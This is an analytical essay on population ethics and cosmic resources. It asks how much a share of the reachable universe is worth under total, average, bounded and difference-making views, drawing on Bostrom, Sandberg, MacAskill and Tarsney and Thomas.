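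Future technology might also make welfare closer to linear in resources for a fixed population. MacAskill mentioned indefinite life extension, which could make a person's welfare proportional to the number of happy years lived. In 2003, Bostrom noted that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of much more modest means, but added that advanced technology could turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, with returns that need not fall sharply. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers digital people who buy extra hardware to think faster, and so live more subjective years in each calendar year. At low speeds the gains would be nearly proportional to the cost, but each further increase would cost more as speeds approached the limits of technology.

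MacAskill imagined a being whose wellbeing is proportional to the resources it receives. The possibility of such a being makes average utilitarianism more demanding than it first appears, because an average utilitarian could give it everything. Average wellbeing would then be the total divided by the number of people who have ever lived, and since that number is fixed, the average would also be linear in resources.

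Long lives also complicate Bostrom's advice to put safety first. If nobody now alive will benefit from settling space, he roughly estimates that extinction would take about 40 years of life from each existing person. For a person-affecting utilitarian, that would be a disaster comparable to other great human tragedies. But if present people have even a 1 percent chance of living to enjoy an astronomical future, she must weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age first. The second risk gives her a reason to favour speed, and a total utilitarian doesn't share this reason.

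### Large minds, distance and the cost of research

The copying argument assumes a galaxy is large enough to contain the best arrangement. That could be false if the best arrangement is a single enormous mind. Shulman and Bostrom compare how fast a mind's welfare and its resource use grow with its size. Vast numbers of tiny minds produce the most welfare if welfare grows more slowly than resource use, and a few giant minds do if it grows faster. They think it would be something of a coincidence if human-sized minds were best. Much of the human brain processes detailed vision, for instance, yet blind people appear to be just as aware as anyone else.

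Suppose a mind that uses *c* units of resources has a welfare of *c*ᵃ. If *a* is less than 1, the best plan is to build as many of the smallest possible minds as resources allow, so doubling the resources doubles the value. If *a* is greater than 1, it is best to put everything into one mind, and value grows faster than resources. One percent of the resources would then produce about 0.6 percent of the total possible value if *a* were 1.1, and only 0.01 percent if *a* were 2.

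The speed of light limits these gains from scale. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a message would take 326 million years to cross a civilisation the size of a supercluster. They also cite an estimate that the expansion of space will isolate typical clusters of galaxies from each other in about 120 billion years. After that, no mind could span two clusters, and clusters could no longer specialise and trade with each other. A large enough share of the cosmos would contain many separate clusters, each with its own largest possible minds and economy, so returns would become constant again.

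We can use the same source to estimate how large a share that takes. A civilisation that expands at 99 percent of light speed could reach about 69,000 times the mass of a single supercluster. A 1 percent share would hold the equivalent of nearly 700 superclusters, and a 0.01 percent share only about seven, so very small shares are more likely to lose some economies of scale.

Some goals require the whole civilisation to stay in contact. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of knowledge that everyone shares, and contrast it with happiness or beauty that is valuable wherever it occurs. If contact is essential, settling galaxies beyond the home supercluster adds little value unless their matter can be brought back. They estimate that settlers who travelled at light speed and sent matter home could collect about 2,700 times the mass of the home supercluster. Only 7.7 percent of the reachable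 mass would survive the process, and the yield would be a hundred times lower if gas and dark matter could not serve as fuel. A total utilitarian could avoid that loss by using matter where it is.

Other goals might produce increasing returns at every scale. In the 2025 discussion, the researcher Tyler John gave the example of holistic views, on which a whole arranged in a particular way is worth more than its parts. Separability is false on these views, so the copying argument does not apply to them.

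Distance causes a mild kind of diminishing returns, because settlers reach the farthest galaxies last. Settlers who relied on starlight could lose a great deal if they arrived after the stars had burned out. Those who could convert matter directly into energy would lose little, because a typical star turns only about 0.07 percent of its mass into light and other radiation over its lifetime.

The total value depends heavily on which materials are usable, because Sandberg and colleagues estimate that dark matter makes up about 85 percent of the reachable mass and stars less than 1 percent. But uncertainty about usable materials, like uncertainty about the number of galaxies, hardly affects the fraction of total value lost by giving up a given share of the resources.

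Knutsson notes that Shulman's measure leaves out the resources needed to design and build the optimised hardware and its software. Research that only has to be done once produces increasing returns, because it takes up a larger fraction of a small share than of a large one. The effect is tiny unless the research takes an extraordinary amount of resources. If it used up one galaxy, someone with a 1 percent share would have 199,999,999 galaxies left. If it used up 100 million, half the share would be gone, and the rest would be worth about 0.5 percent of what the owner of everything could achieve. Neighbours could avoid repeating the research by sharing the design.

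### Computing in a colder universe

If valuable lives run on computers, the number of lives may depend on temperature. Erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. A computer can avoid most erasures in principle, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it will cool to about 10⁻³⁰ degrees over the next 1.4 trillion years, so a joule saved until then could erase up to 10³⁰ times as many bits. The mass of the Earth could then power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today. They suggest that we may see no alien civilisations because those civilisations are waiting for the universe to cool.

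On this account, when an owner uses energy could matter far more than how much they own. Someone who saved a 1 percent share for the cold era could perform up to 10²⁸ times as many erasures as someone who used the whole universe's energy now. But if two owners wait equally long, the value of both shares grows by the same factor, so value remains linear in resources.

Waste heat can make the relationship between resources and value less than linear. In the model that Sandberg and colleagues use, a civilisation of fixed size runs hotter as it uses more power, so its erasures per second rise only as the three-quarters power of its energy use. Doubling the power yields 68 percent more computation. Building a second, separate copy of the civilisation, with its own surface for shedding heat, yields 100 percent more.

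Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the argument for waiting. They say the scarce resource is negentropy, which measures how far a system is from complete disorder, and that one bit of it erases one bit of error at any temperature. The universe is full of hot and cold objects, and an ideal engine running between two of them could power erasures and put the waste entropy into the colder one. A civilisation could do this now without giving up any later gain. Sandberg and colleagues had in effect assumed that it must dump its waste entropy into the background radiation.

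Waiting would help only once the civilisation controlled all the matter it could reach and had brought it to a single temperature. Even then, Bennett and colleagues are unsure whether the gain would survive in a more realistic model of the cosmos. Their argument shows that a civilisation need not sit idle, but it does not make the returns to resources non-linear either. In their equation for the final stage, the number of erasures is proportional to how much heat the stored matter holds per degree, so twice as much of the same matter allows twice as many erasures.

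Black holes might be an exception. Sandberg and colleagues mention that large ones are now colder than the background radiation and could be used to dump heat. *curved space and monsters* (2007), a note on a physics paper, gives the conventional view that a black hole's entropy depends on its surface area, which grows as the square of its mass, so a hole with twice the mass can hold four times the entropy. If room for waste entropy were the only limit on computation, and each owner could merge all their matter into one hole, a 1 percent share would be worth only 0.01 percent of the whole. But clusters drift out of reach, so increasing returns would stop at the largest mass an owner could bring together in time.

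### Why finite value can still be linear

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that attainable value is finite unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. Cosmic expansion limits how much matter a civilisation can reach, and the eventual decay of matter limits how long the civilisation can use it. They also cite a theoretical limit of about 8 × 10¹²¹ bits on how much information the reachable universe could store. Since brains and computers are physical, they can represent only finitely many different values.

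Sandberg and Manheim argue that even a person who would give up any number of bananas to save one life doesn't need to assign that life infinite value. The universe can hold only so many bananas, so a large enough finite value leads to the same choices. They concede that any chance of being wrong about the physics could bring infinite value back into the calculation.

Their argument also implies a limit on economic growth. At 2 percent a year, the world economy would grow by a factor of 10⁸⁶⁰ in 100,000 years, but the speed of light would still confine humanity to the Milky Way. Even if humanity converted the galaxy into plutonium, valued at its 2007 price, its present wealth would have grown by only 0.075 percent a year over that time. In the long run, the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is slower than any fixed percentage rate.

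None of this implies diminishing returns to resources. When the time available for expansion doubles, the volume within reach grows at most eightfold, and a value that is linear in resources grows by the same factor. If each galaxy can yield an amount of value *b*, the affectable universe can yield only a finite total, but each additional galaxy adds *b* until there are no more to reach. A bounded value would level off even if the supply of galaxies were unlimited.

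## Resource-satiable and insatiable values, from 2014

In 2003, Bostrom estimated how much a total utilitarian would lose if the stars' resources went unused. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people, he wrote that most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of owning a billion galaxies. He called such preferences "resource-satiable". Total utilitarians are the exception, because they value a billion galaxies a billion times as much as one. The idea is somewhat older than the book, which cites a 2010 paper by Carl Shulman in a footnote.

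Bostrom concluded that if most people are satiable, self-interest should lead them to favour agreements that guarantee everyone a share, even a tiny one. He pointed out that a group containing 90 percent of humanity could raise the other 10 percent to its own level by giving up at most 10 percent of its holdings. If those holdings were galaxies, a satiable member would hardly notice, while a total utilitarian would lose up to a tenth of what he hoped for.

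He repeated the contrast in a March 2025 interview. He compared the wish for a home, a family and some comforts with a value that would lead someone to gamble the world for twice as much.

### How much the lotteries show

Bostrom's lotteries are weaker evidence of satiable values than they look. A one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies has the same expected size as one galaxy, so anyone whose returns diminish at all will prefer a certain galaxy to the lottery ticket. Suppose the value a person gets from resources grows with their square root. One galaxy is then worth about 30,000 times as much to her as the ticket. Yet that galaxy gives her only 0.003 percent of the value of a billion galaxies, so her values are still very far from satiable.

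The same goes for his smaller-scale examples. People rarely stake all their capital on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it, and states rarely risk all their territory for a 10 percent chance of ten times as much. Both patterns show some curvature, but not how early the curve flattens.

We can find that out only if the odds favour the gamble. Someone who would keep one galaxy rather than take an even chance of a billion gets at least half the value of a billion galaxies from the first one. In Bostrom's closest example, he thought most people would prefer an extra 2,000 years of life for certain to a one-in-ten chance of an extra 30,000, although the gamble offers 3,000 years on average. If value grows as some power of the number of years, this choice implies only that the power is below about 0.85. At 0.85, a 1 percent share is worth just 2 percent of the whole. His guess about most people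 may well be right, but none of these choices establishes it.

### Where common aims fall

The table sorts some common aims by shape. Most have variants that belong in a different row.

| What someone cares about | Usual shape | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Personal comfort and survival | Satiable | One person can use only so much |
| Family and other existing people | Satiable | There are few of them, by cosmic standards |
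| Earth, a species or a tradition | Satiable | The thing to preserve has a fixed size |
| A nation or religion that wants adherents without limit | Resource-hungry | Every settled galaxy has room for more |
| Knowledge | Concave, perhaps satiable | Each discovery counts once, and later ones cost more |
| Art | Satiable or resource-hungry | It depends on whether sheer size or number matters |
| Total utilitarianism | Resource-hungry | Each galaxy can hold about as much happiness as the last |
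| Minimising suffering everywhere | Depends on the neighbours | Empty galaxies need no attention, cruel ones do |
| Collecting galaxies, building monuments, copying oneself | Resource-hungry | Each new item can count as much as the last |
| Having more than a rival | No fixed shape | It depends on what the rival has |

Comfort is the easiest value to satisfy. If one star can support a hundred billion people in common-sense utopia, the 8 billion now alive would need 8 percent of one star. But longer lives could use much more, as Bostrom noted in 2003. In *Superintelligence* he suggested that a thousand times the money might buy people who run as software a subjective life a thousand times as long.

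Even then, he argued, physics limits what one person can use. Later moments of a life build on earlier ones, so they have to happen in order, and no computer can perform unlimited steps in sequence. Signals take longer to cross a bigger machine, quantum effects limit how small its parts can be, and a dense enough machine collapses into a black hole. Past some point, more galaxies cannot lengthen a single life, even for someone who values every extra year equally. The desire for personal survival therefore still looks satiable on a cosmic scale, though satisfying it would perhaps take the resources of far more than one star.

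People who want to survive are much less flexible about time than about resources. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that for anyone who cares about their own or their family's survival, a great deal may depend on whether life-extending technology arrives before they die. Such a person could give up nearly every galaxy without regret, yet object strongly to a fifty-year delay. For a total utilitarian who is certain the galaxies will eventually be settled, the same delay reduces the total value by about one part in 100 million.

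In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom observed that an agent who cared only about its home planet could still use distant resources to build defences and work out better ways of running the planet. Once probes can copy themselves, claiming another galaxy takes almost no resources, so even a tiny gain in safety would justify it. People with satiable aims might therefore expand, but they would still lose little by sharing. If one star's resources give a 99 percent chance of keeping Earth safe for good, the rest of the universe can raise that chance by at most 1 percentage point. The exception is when the neighbours themselves are the danger, because safety then depends on relative strength, and giving them 99 percent of everything could be fatal.

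Some conservation ideals have no limit on how much of the universe they cover. A person who wants every lifeless world left untouched loses something with each galaxy that settlers reach, even though she would never use those galaxies herself.

### Believers, discoveries and suffering

A nation may want only its own land and language to last, which takes very little. Its aims become linear in resources if it wants as many citizens as possible and counts each one equally. Religions differ in the same way. A community that wants to keep its rites alive needs only a few villages, whereas missionaries who count converts could use every galaxy. Other missionaries want everyone to believe, so they care about the fraction of believers rather than the number. One star of believers satisfies them completely if the other galaxies are empty, but if unbelievers settle there, a 1 percent share may leave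 them with only 1 percent of their goal.

Knowledge probably has steeply diminishing returns, since proving a theorem again in a second galaxy adds nothing. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to one chapter of Bostrom's book, gives his estimate that the resources within reach could perform at least 10⁸⁵ computing operations. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each tenfold increase in computing brings the same number of new discoveries. A 1 percent share would allow 10⁸³ operations and yield 83/85 of the discoveries, or about 98 percent. The assumption could easily be wrong, and a 1 percent share would still miss the most important discovery if that discovery needed more than 10⁸³ operations.

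A person who cares about art might be content with a finite number of masterpieces, which would fit around one star. But if she values the scale of a work, or counts each new work as much as the last, she could use whole galaxies.

Suffering needs separate treatment because the simple formula for the loss from sharing treats whatever the neighbours do as neutral. Imagine someone whose only aim is to minimize suffering. If the rest of the universe would otherwise stay empty, he needs no galaxies, since an empty galaxy contains no suffering. If other people would fill it with suffering at a steady rate per galaxy, he prevents the same amount with each galaxy he controls. With a 1 percent share, he then achieves 1 percent of what he could with everything, so he is as resource-hungry as a total utilitarian.

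But he has no use for the galaxies themselves, so he can accept a kind of deal that a total utilitarian could not. Suppose the neighbours keep 99 percent of the universe and bind themselves to remove 99 percent of the suffering they would have caused there. That leaves 0.99 percent of the original suffering, so he loses less than 1 percent of his goal. This depends on whether he can trust the neighbours' promise. He may also need ships of his own if animals or aliens suffer on worlds that nobody has settled.

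### Collectors, copies and rivals

Bostrom described ordinary selfish preferences as fairly satiable, and his main example of a linear value was an ethical theory, but altruists can be satiable too. Someone who cares only about the 8 billion people now alive is an altruist, and a fraction of one star could give them all good lives.

Selfish aims can also be linear in resources. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several examples. A person might think 2,000 identical blissful copies of himself exactly twice as good as 1,000. He might want to own galaxies for their own sake, as a collector might, or want ever more shrines to himself while knowing that they benefit nobody else. Copies avoid the physical limit on a single life because they can all run at once. Bostrom noted this too. He doubted that the average person would value each further copy as much as the one before,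 though nobody has been able to test this.

Whether a collector is resource-hungry depends on the collection. Forethought imagines a multimillionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most of their owners would rather have his money. The coins are few, so his wish is satiable. A collector of galaxies wants the same galaxies that everyone else is dividing, and has no reason to stop while any are left.

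Positional aims, which concern having more than someone else, have no fixed curve relating a person's resources to her satisfaction, because her satisfaction also depends on what others have. If a person wants only a larger share than her rival, she is completely satisfied with 1 percent when the rival has half a percent, but not at all with 49 percent when the rival has 51. Doubling everyone's holdings doesn't change how satisfied she is. As Bostrom wrote, if several people each want to top the Forbes rich list, no amount of resources can satisfy them all.

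A positional aim can still take very few resources to satisfy. A person who wants more stars than a neighbour needs only two if the neighbour is happy with one. Problems arise when two people compete on the same measure. Forethought mentions people who want more galactic-scale art installations than their rival has. Each new installation gives the rival a reason to build another, so the contest could use up everything both of them own. If they agreed to stop at ten each, they would be tied, just as they would be at ten million each.

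### Is there plenty to go round?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also argued that humanity could waste some resources and still have enough for everyone, because the resources within reach are so vast. He was discussing how to design a superintelligent AI, and he advised aiming for a reliable result, even if that meant accepting some unnecessary constraints, rather than trying to get every detail exactly right.

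*Superintelligence* describes the observable universe as containing more than one vacant galaxy for each living person. Most of those galaxies are out of reach, but *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number open to colonisation at about 4 billion. That is half a galaxy, or about 250 billion stars, for each person, which is ample for anyone with modest wants. Bostrom's estimate of 10⁸⁵ operations is enough to run 10⁵⁸ human lives on computers, or more than 10⁴⁸ for each person now alive.

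In 2015, an online reading group discussed the book, and one reply came out of that discussion. It held that much of the universe matters on an aggregative view, which adds up everyone's good, but not on some plausible alternatives. On the aggregative view, if each person gains less and less from extra resources, the best response is to create more people until resources are no longer so plentiful.

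The total utilitarian responded to a hundredfold increase in resources by creating a hundred times as many people. By the same logic, she would use all 10²² stars to create about 10³³ people.

Population growth could also use up the spare stars, even if no one adopted an aggregative view. A population of 8 billion that grew by 1 percent a year would reach 10³³ in about 5,300 years, if it could somehow spread fast enough to find room. Existing people may have all they could want, but their descendants will have plenty only if something limits population growth.

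Bostrom anticipated part of this reply. In the next chapter he said that his argument for guaranteed shares assumes satiable preferences, and that several prominent ethical theories don't fit that assumption. His advice to put reliability first doesn't depend on satiability, because total utilitarians have their own reason to put safety first. But they lose something they value whenever they give up resources, while a person who needs only one star could give up 99 percent of the universe for extra safety without missing any of it.

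### People with both kinds of values

Most people care about more than one thing. Someone may want a comfortable life above all, but also slightly prefer that distant galaxies contain happy strangers. Once she is comfortable, she will use all her remaining resources for the second wish.

Suppose that spending *x* stars on her own comfort is worth 1 − e^(−*x*) to her, which never exceeds 1, and that each galaxy of happy strangers adds another billionth. If she owned the whole affectable universe, she would spend stars on her own comfort until the next one would be worth as much to her if spent on the strangers. With 500 billion stars in an average galaxy, she reaches that point after about 48 stars, and the rest, nearly 10²², go to the strangers. If she cared a thousand times less about them, she would keep about 55 stars, and they would still get almost everything.

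How much she would lose by sharing depends heavily on how strongly she cares about strangers. If she values each galaxy of strangers at a billionth, 20 billion of them are worth 20, and the whole universe is worth 21 to her. A 1 percent share is worth 1.2, so by accepting it she loses 94 percent of the value. If she values each galaxy at a trillionth, the strangers are worth only 0.02, and she loses about 2 percent by accepting the same share. Both versions of her would use the universe almost identically, but the first is resource-hungry and the second is satiable.

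Few people could say whether a distant galaxy of happy strangers matters to them a billionth or a trillionth as much as their own comfort. Asking what they would risk would help more than asking what they would do with unlimited wealth, because they would give nearly all of that wealth away in either case. Someone whose concern is a trillionth would give up a secure 1 percent share of everything only for a better than 98 percent chance of getting it all, while someone whose concern is a billionth would accept a 6 percent chance.

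Forethought applies the same reasoning about marginal spending to whether very rich societies will become altruistic. Returns usually diminish faster for spending on self-interested wants than on altruistic ones, so even people with a weak wish to do good could end up spending most of a vast fortune on it. Forethought accepts that this would raise the share that goes to altruism, but doubts that altruism would get most of the resources. By the same reasoning, spending would shift towards whichever wish has the most slowly diminishing returns, and that could be a wish for copies, shrines or the spread of an ideology.

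Forethought also cites how much billionaires give away now. Together they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent real return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that return. This is weak evidence that wealth alone doesn't make people generous. It is even weaker evidence about whether billionaires have all the comforts they want, because they mostly don't spend the rest of their money on comforts. Some may be reinvesting it to give more later, and others to stay ahead of one another.

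## Why a ceiling on value may not matter in a very large universe, from 2014

How much a galaxy is worth to someone may depend on how much else exists. This idea has led to the surprising conclusions that a total utilitarian might have reason to give up influence in this universe, and that someone whose value has a ceiling might want resources as much as a total utilitarian does.

### A bargain with larger universes

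In *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2014) considered whether this universe has enough potential value for a total utilitarian to hold out for it. He used the "moral parliament", a model that Bostrom and Ord proposed for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how plausible she finds it, and the delegates bargain over what she should do. Dai imagined them trading votes between universes with different amounts of computing power.

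Suppose two delegates each hold half the votes. One is a total utilitarian, and the other defends common-sense aims that a single star could meet. They think they are equally likely to live in a small universe or in one a million times larger. The common-sense delegate has as much at stake in either universe, but the utilitarian has a million times more at stake in the large one. The utilitarian offers the common-sense delegate all his votes in the small universe if she gives him 49 of her 50 percentage points in the large one. Her average share of the votes rises from 50 to 50.5 percent, and the value he expects to achieve nearly doubles, though he has no say if the universe turns out to be small.

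Nobody ever made such a deal. The 2018 sequel, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, restates Dai's argument that a total utilitarian should have made the deal, so it would be rational for him to behave as if he had. He would then let other people use the galaxies here as they wish, and he would receive nothing in this universe in return.

That step is easy to resist. Someone who knows he is in the small universe only loses by honouring an imaginary contract of this kind, even though people who honour such contracts do better on average, judged from before they know which universe they are in. Dai accepted in the sequel that a total utilitarian may have reasons to reject the argument.

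The sequel gives another reason to look beyond this universe's galaxies. This universe might be a simulation inside a far richer one, perhaps one that could support 3^^^3 human lives. (Written as repeated powers, that number is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s.) Humanity's superintelligent descendants could use some of their resources to search for such a universe and work out how to influence it. They might exploit a flaw in the computer that runs the simulation, or appeal to the simulators' altruism or wish for company.

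A total utilitarian who took this seriously would want galaxies partly as resources for research. Dai warned that mistakes would be easy to make, because no experiment could check the reasoning. He was also unsure whether the plan resembles "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger extracts money by promising an absurdly large reward.

### A small part of a large total

In "No Easy Eutopia", MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a value with a ceiling is still roughly linear in practice if the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, because humanity can change so little of the total. This universe-wide view applies its value function to everything that exists, including civilisations humanity can never reach. The argument does not cover difference-making views, which consider only what humanity adds.

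Take a universe-wide view with a smooth, concave function *u*. Let *B* be the amount of good that exists whatever humanity does, and let *x* be the amount that humanity could add by using the whole affectable universe. Someone who controls a share *s* can add *sx*. A short enough stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight, so if the slope of *u* hardly changes between *B* and *B* + *x*, then

*u*(*B* + *sx*) − *u*(*B*) ≈ *s* × [*u*(*B* + *x*) − *u*(*B*)].

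A 1 percent share therefore yields roughly 1 percent of the attainable gain, even though *u* is concave. The table shows how this happens for two curves as the background grows. The first is the logarithm of *V*, the total amount of good. The second is *V*/(*V* + *c*), which has a ceiling of 1 and reaches 1/2 when *V* equals *c*. Here *c* is one ten-billionth of *x*, or about two galaxies' worth of good.

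| Good that exists anyway, *B* | Value of a 1% share, logarithm | Value of a 1% share, curve with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ × *x* | about 80% | more than 99.99% |
| 0.01 × *x* | 15% | about 50% |
| Equal to *x* | 1.4% | 2% |
| 10⁶ × *x* | 1% | 1% |

The logarithmic column uses the formula ln(1 + *sx*/*B*) / ln(1 + *x*/*B*), which is the logarithmic curve from the start of the report with *K* equal to *x*/*B*. Setting *K* at 10¹⁰ therefore meant assuming that the rest of existence contains only about two galaxies' worth of good. If it contains as much good as humanity could ever create, someone with this value who accepts a 1 percent share loses almost 99 percent of what the whole would be worth to her. If it contains much more, she should bargain just as a total utilitarian would.

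The exponential curve, *u* = 1 − e^(−*V*/*c*), is an exception. The background multiplies every gain by the same factor, e^(−*B*/*c*), which cancels out when one gain is divided by another. If a 1 percent share is worth 99.995 percent of the whole in an empty universe, it is worth the same percentage in a crowded one. A curve is nearly straight only when *x* is small compared with the distance over which the slope changes, and on the exponential curve that distance is always *c*, however much already exists. The argument therefore covers many bounded universe-wide views, but not all.

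### How crowded the universe would have to be

Tarsney and Thomas estimate that the whole universe is at least 154 times as large as the part humanity could reach. The observable universe contains about 20 times as many galaxies as humanity could reach. Astronomers have not detected any positive curvature of space, which implies that the whole universe is at least 7.7 times as large as the observable part. Its size has no known upper limit. If equally successful civilisations fill the rest, 1 percent of the reachable part is worth about 1.003 percent as much as all of it on the logarithmic curve. But Tarsney and Thomas call the existence of such civilisations entirely speculative.

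That uncertainty greatly affects how someone with the logarithmic value would bargain. Suppose she is 99 percent sure that *B* is a million times *x*, and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is only a ten-billionth of *x*. Everything humanity could do would raise the logarithm by about a millionth in the crowded universe and by 23 in the nearly empty one. The nearly empty case dominates her expected value, so a 1 percent share is still worth about 80 percent of the whole to her. She would start to bargain like a total utilitarian only if she thought the chance of a nearly empty universe was well below one in 20 million.

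The same figures show that in a more crowded universe, this value becomes closer to linear, but less is at stake on it. Someone who is unsure whether to accept it might therefore give it little weight. On a linear view, the stakes don't shrink. *Infinite Ethics*, an essay on Bostrom's website, imagines a hundred thousand other planets whose civilisations had their own holocausts, and points out that the one humans caused would still have added an enormous amount of suffering.

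### Average utilitarianism with a large background

Average utilitarianism also becomes linear when enough other people exist. Suppose that *Z* people live elsewhere with an average welfare of *c*, and that humanity could add *n* people with a welfare of *w*. Using a share *s* of the resources raises the overall average by

*sn*(*w* − *c*) / (*sn* + *Z*).

If *Z* is tiny, a 1 percent share raises the average almost as much as the whole would. If *Z* is vastly larger than *n*, the denominator hardly changes with *s*, so the gain is proportional to the number of people added. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, as the background population grows, average utilitarianism and variable value views both come to agree with a critical-level view whose critical level is *c*.

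A large background population can change whether an average utilitarian sees her neighbours as a threat. In the earlier example, she settled 10¹⁸ people at welfare 10, and her neighbours lowered the average by adding 9.9 × 10¹⁹ people at welfare 1. If 10²⁶ people already live elsewhere with an average welfare of 0, both groups raise the average, and the neighbours raise it almost ten times as much as she does.

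Earth's past alone can't provide a background population that large. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs went extinct, and at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates over the past 500 million years. If each star can support a hundred billion people, 1 percent of the affectable universe has room for 10³¹ people at once, 20 billion times that number of vertebrates. An average utilitarian who considered only Earth's history could therefore still get nearly everything she wanted from that 1 percent.

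Past animals matter more when the future population is smaller. Tarsney and Thomas consider 10¹⁰ people alive today at welfare 1, and 10¹⁷ future people at welfare 2 who will exist only if humanity avoids a catastrophe that has a 50 percent chance of happening. With no background population, an average utilitarian would ask people today to give up about two billionths of their welfare to cut that risk by one in a billion. With 10²⁰ background lives at welfare 0, she would ask for 2 percent. If small animals count for less, in proportion to their lifespan and number of cortical neurons, past mammals would count as only about 10¹³ lives, and the sacrifice would be about four millionths.

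Some theories that reject separability do not become linear. One resembles geometrism, except that it ranks everyone together from worst off to best off and gives the most weight to the welfare of the worst off. With a large background, this leads to extreme priority for the worse off. Adding one excellent life, just below the best in the background, can make things so much worse that no number of even better lives would make up for it. Tarsney and Thomas call this the "Snobbish Conclusion" and say it seems crazy to them.

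An average utilitarian could try to exclude the background by counting only people who live in the future that her choices can affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better. It also gives people who hold the same theory conflicting aims. In their example, A must create either one person at welfare 0, who will be gone before B chooses, or one person at −1, who will live later. B then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

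If A creates the person at 0, B ignores that life because it is over, and creates the one person at 6. The average from A's point of view is 3. If A creates the person at −1, B has to count that life, and gets a higher average by creating the three people at 5. The average is then 3.5, so A chooses the miserable life. But the person at 0 followed by the three people at 5 would have been better by both A's and B's standards.

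Including the background makes average utilitarians open to manipulation. Tarsney and Thomas imagine a Milky Way full of average utilitarians and an Andromeda Galaxy full of total utilitarians, where the two groups can only exchange messages. The Andromedans could give the people in the Milky Way reason to maximise total welfare, as the Andromedans want, by creating an astronomical number of bland lives with welfare near 0 and sending evidence of them. Tarsney and Thomas don't regard this as a weighty objection. If the two groups were competing for the same galaxies, the trick could also backfire, because neighbours who had been content with a small share would now want far more.

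### Counting only the difference humanity makes

A difference-making view can stay satiable however crowded the universe is, because *B* does not appear in its formula. If *u*(0) is 0, a share *s* is worth *u*(*sx*)/*u*(*x*) of the whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On these views, what happens inside the bubble matters in the same way however many other bubbles there are. For such a view to be satiable, its ceiling must still be low enough for humanity to get near it.

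MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that such views face major problems, including violations of stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness, and more likely to reach some level. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a coin toss. The version below shows how good the whole world will be.

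| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Option A gives equal chances of 20 and 10, while option B gives equal chances of 21 and 10, so B dominates A. But A makes a difference of 10 in either case, whereas B makes a difference of either 0 or 21. If someone values the square root of the difference she makes, A is worth about 3.2 to her and B about 2.3, so she chooses A. A low ceiling strengthens this preference for the dominated option. If increasing the difference beyond 10 adds no value, A is worth 10 and B is worth 5, and B would still be worth 5 if the 21 became a trillion.

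Greaves and colleagues show that groups can do badly in a similar way. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does some harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. Suppose the harm is as bad as losing half a life, and each man values the square root of the difference he makes. Both then choose the safe project, and the total gain is equivalent to saving three lives. If both had chosen their risky projects, they would certainly have saved four.

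Treating humanity as a single agent would prevent this among humans, because Rio and Renzo would then care about the difference they make together. Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should stop at any particular boundary. If humanity and a distant civilisation each cared only about their own contribution, they could face the same problem as Rio and Renzo.

A defender can reply that the conflict with stochastic dominance arises only when the agent is uncertain about the rest of the world. If the coin toss changed only what she achieved, and the world without her were at 10 however the coin landed, the option that was better for the world would also make the better difference. But nobody knows how much good exists beyond what we can observe, so this reply is of limited use here.

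Another reply is that many people with satiable values care about particular things, such as their family's safety or their species' flourishing, and never meant to rank whole universes. Greaves and colleagues conclude only that preferences like Rio's and Renzo's are not purely benevolent, and they leave open whether other considerations, such as a desire for a meaningful life, could justify them. This defence works for most of the everyday aims that Bostrom called satiable, but not for the claim that a single flourishing solar system is almost as good for the world as billions of galaxies of happy people.

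That person could instead apply the exponential curve to the whole universe. A better total always has a higher value on this curve, so the curve respects stochastic dominance, and one star can still provide nearly all of the attainable gain. But gains count for far more in emptier universes. If *c* is the value of one common-sense utopia, the same small gain counts about 10⁴³ times as much in a universe with a hundred fewer utopias. Someone with these values would give up almost everything humanity could achieve in the fuller universe for a slight improvement in the emptier one.

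### Three ways a classical utilitarian might need less

Classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, are linear about happy lives. But creating as many happy lives as possible in this universe may not be their best option. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three alternatives that might have diminishing returns.

A civilisation that wanted to maximise its chance of producing an infinite amount of value would try the most promising methods first, then less and less likely ones. Suppose each method takes one galaxy to try and adds half as much to the chance of success as the one before. Ten galaxies would then provide 99.9 percent of the attainable chance, and a 1 percent share of the affectable universe would be worth almost as much as all of it. But if each galaxy gave an independent one-in-a-trillion chance, the whole affectable universe would give about a 2 percent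 chance of success and a 1 percent share about 0.02 percent, so returns would be almost exactly linear.

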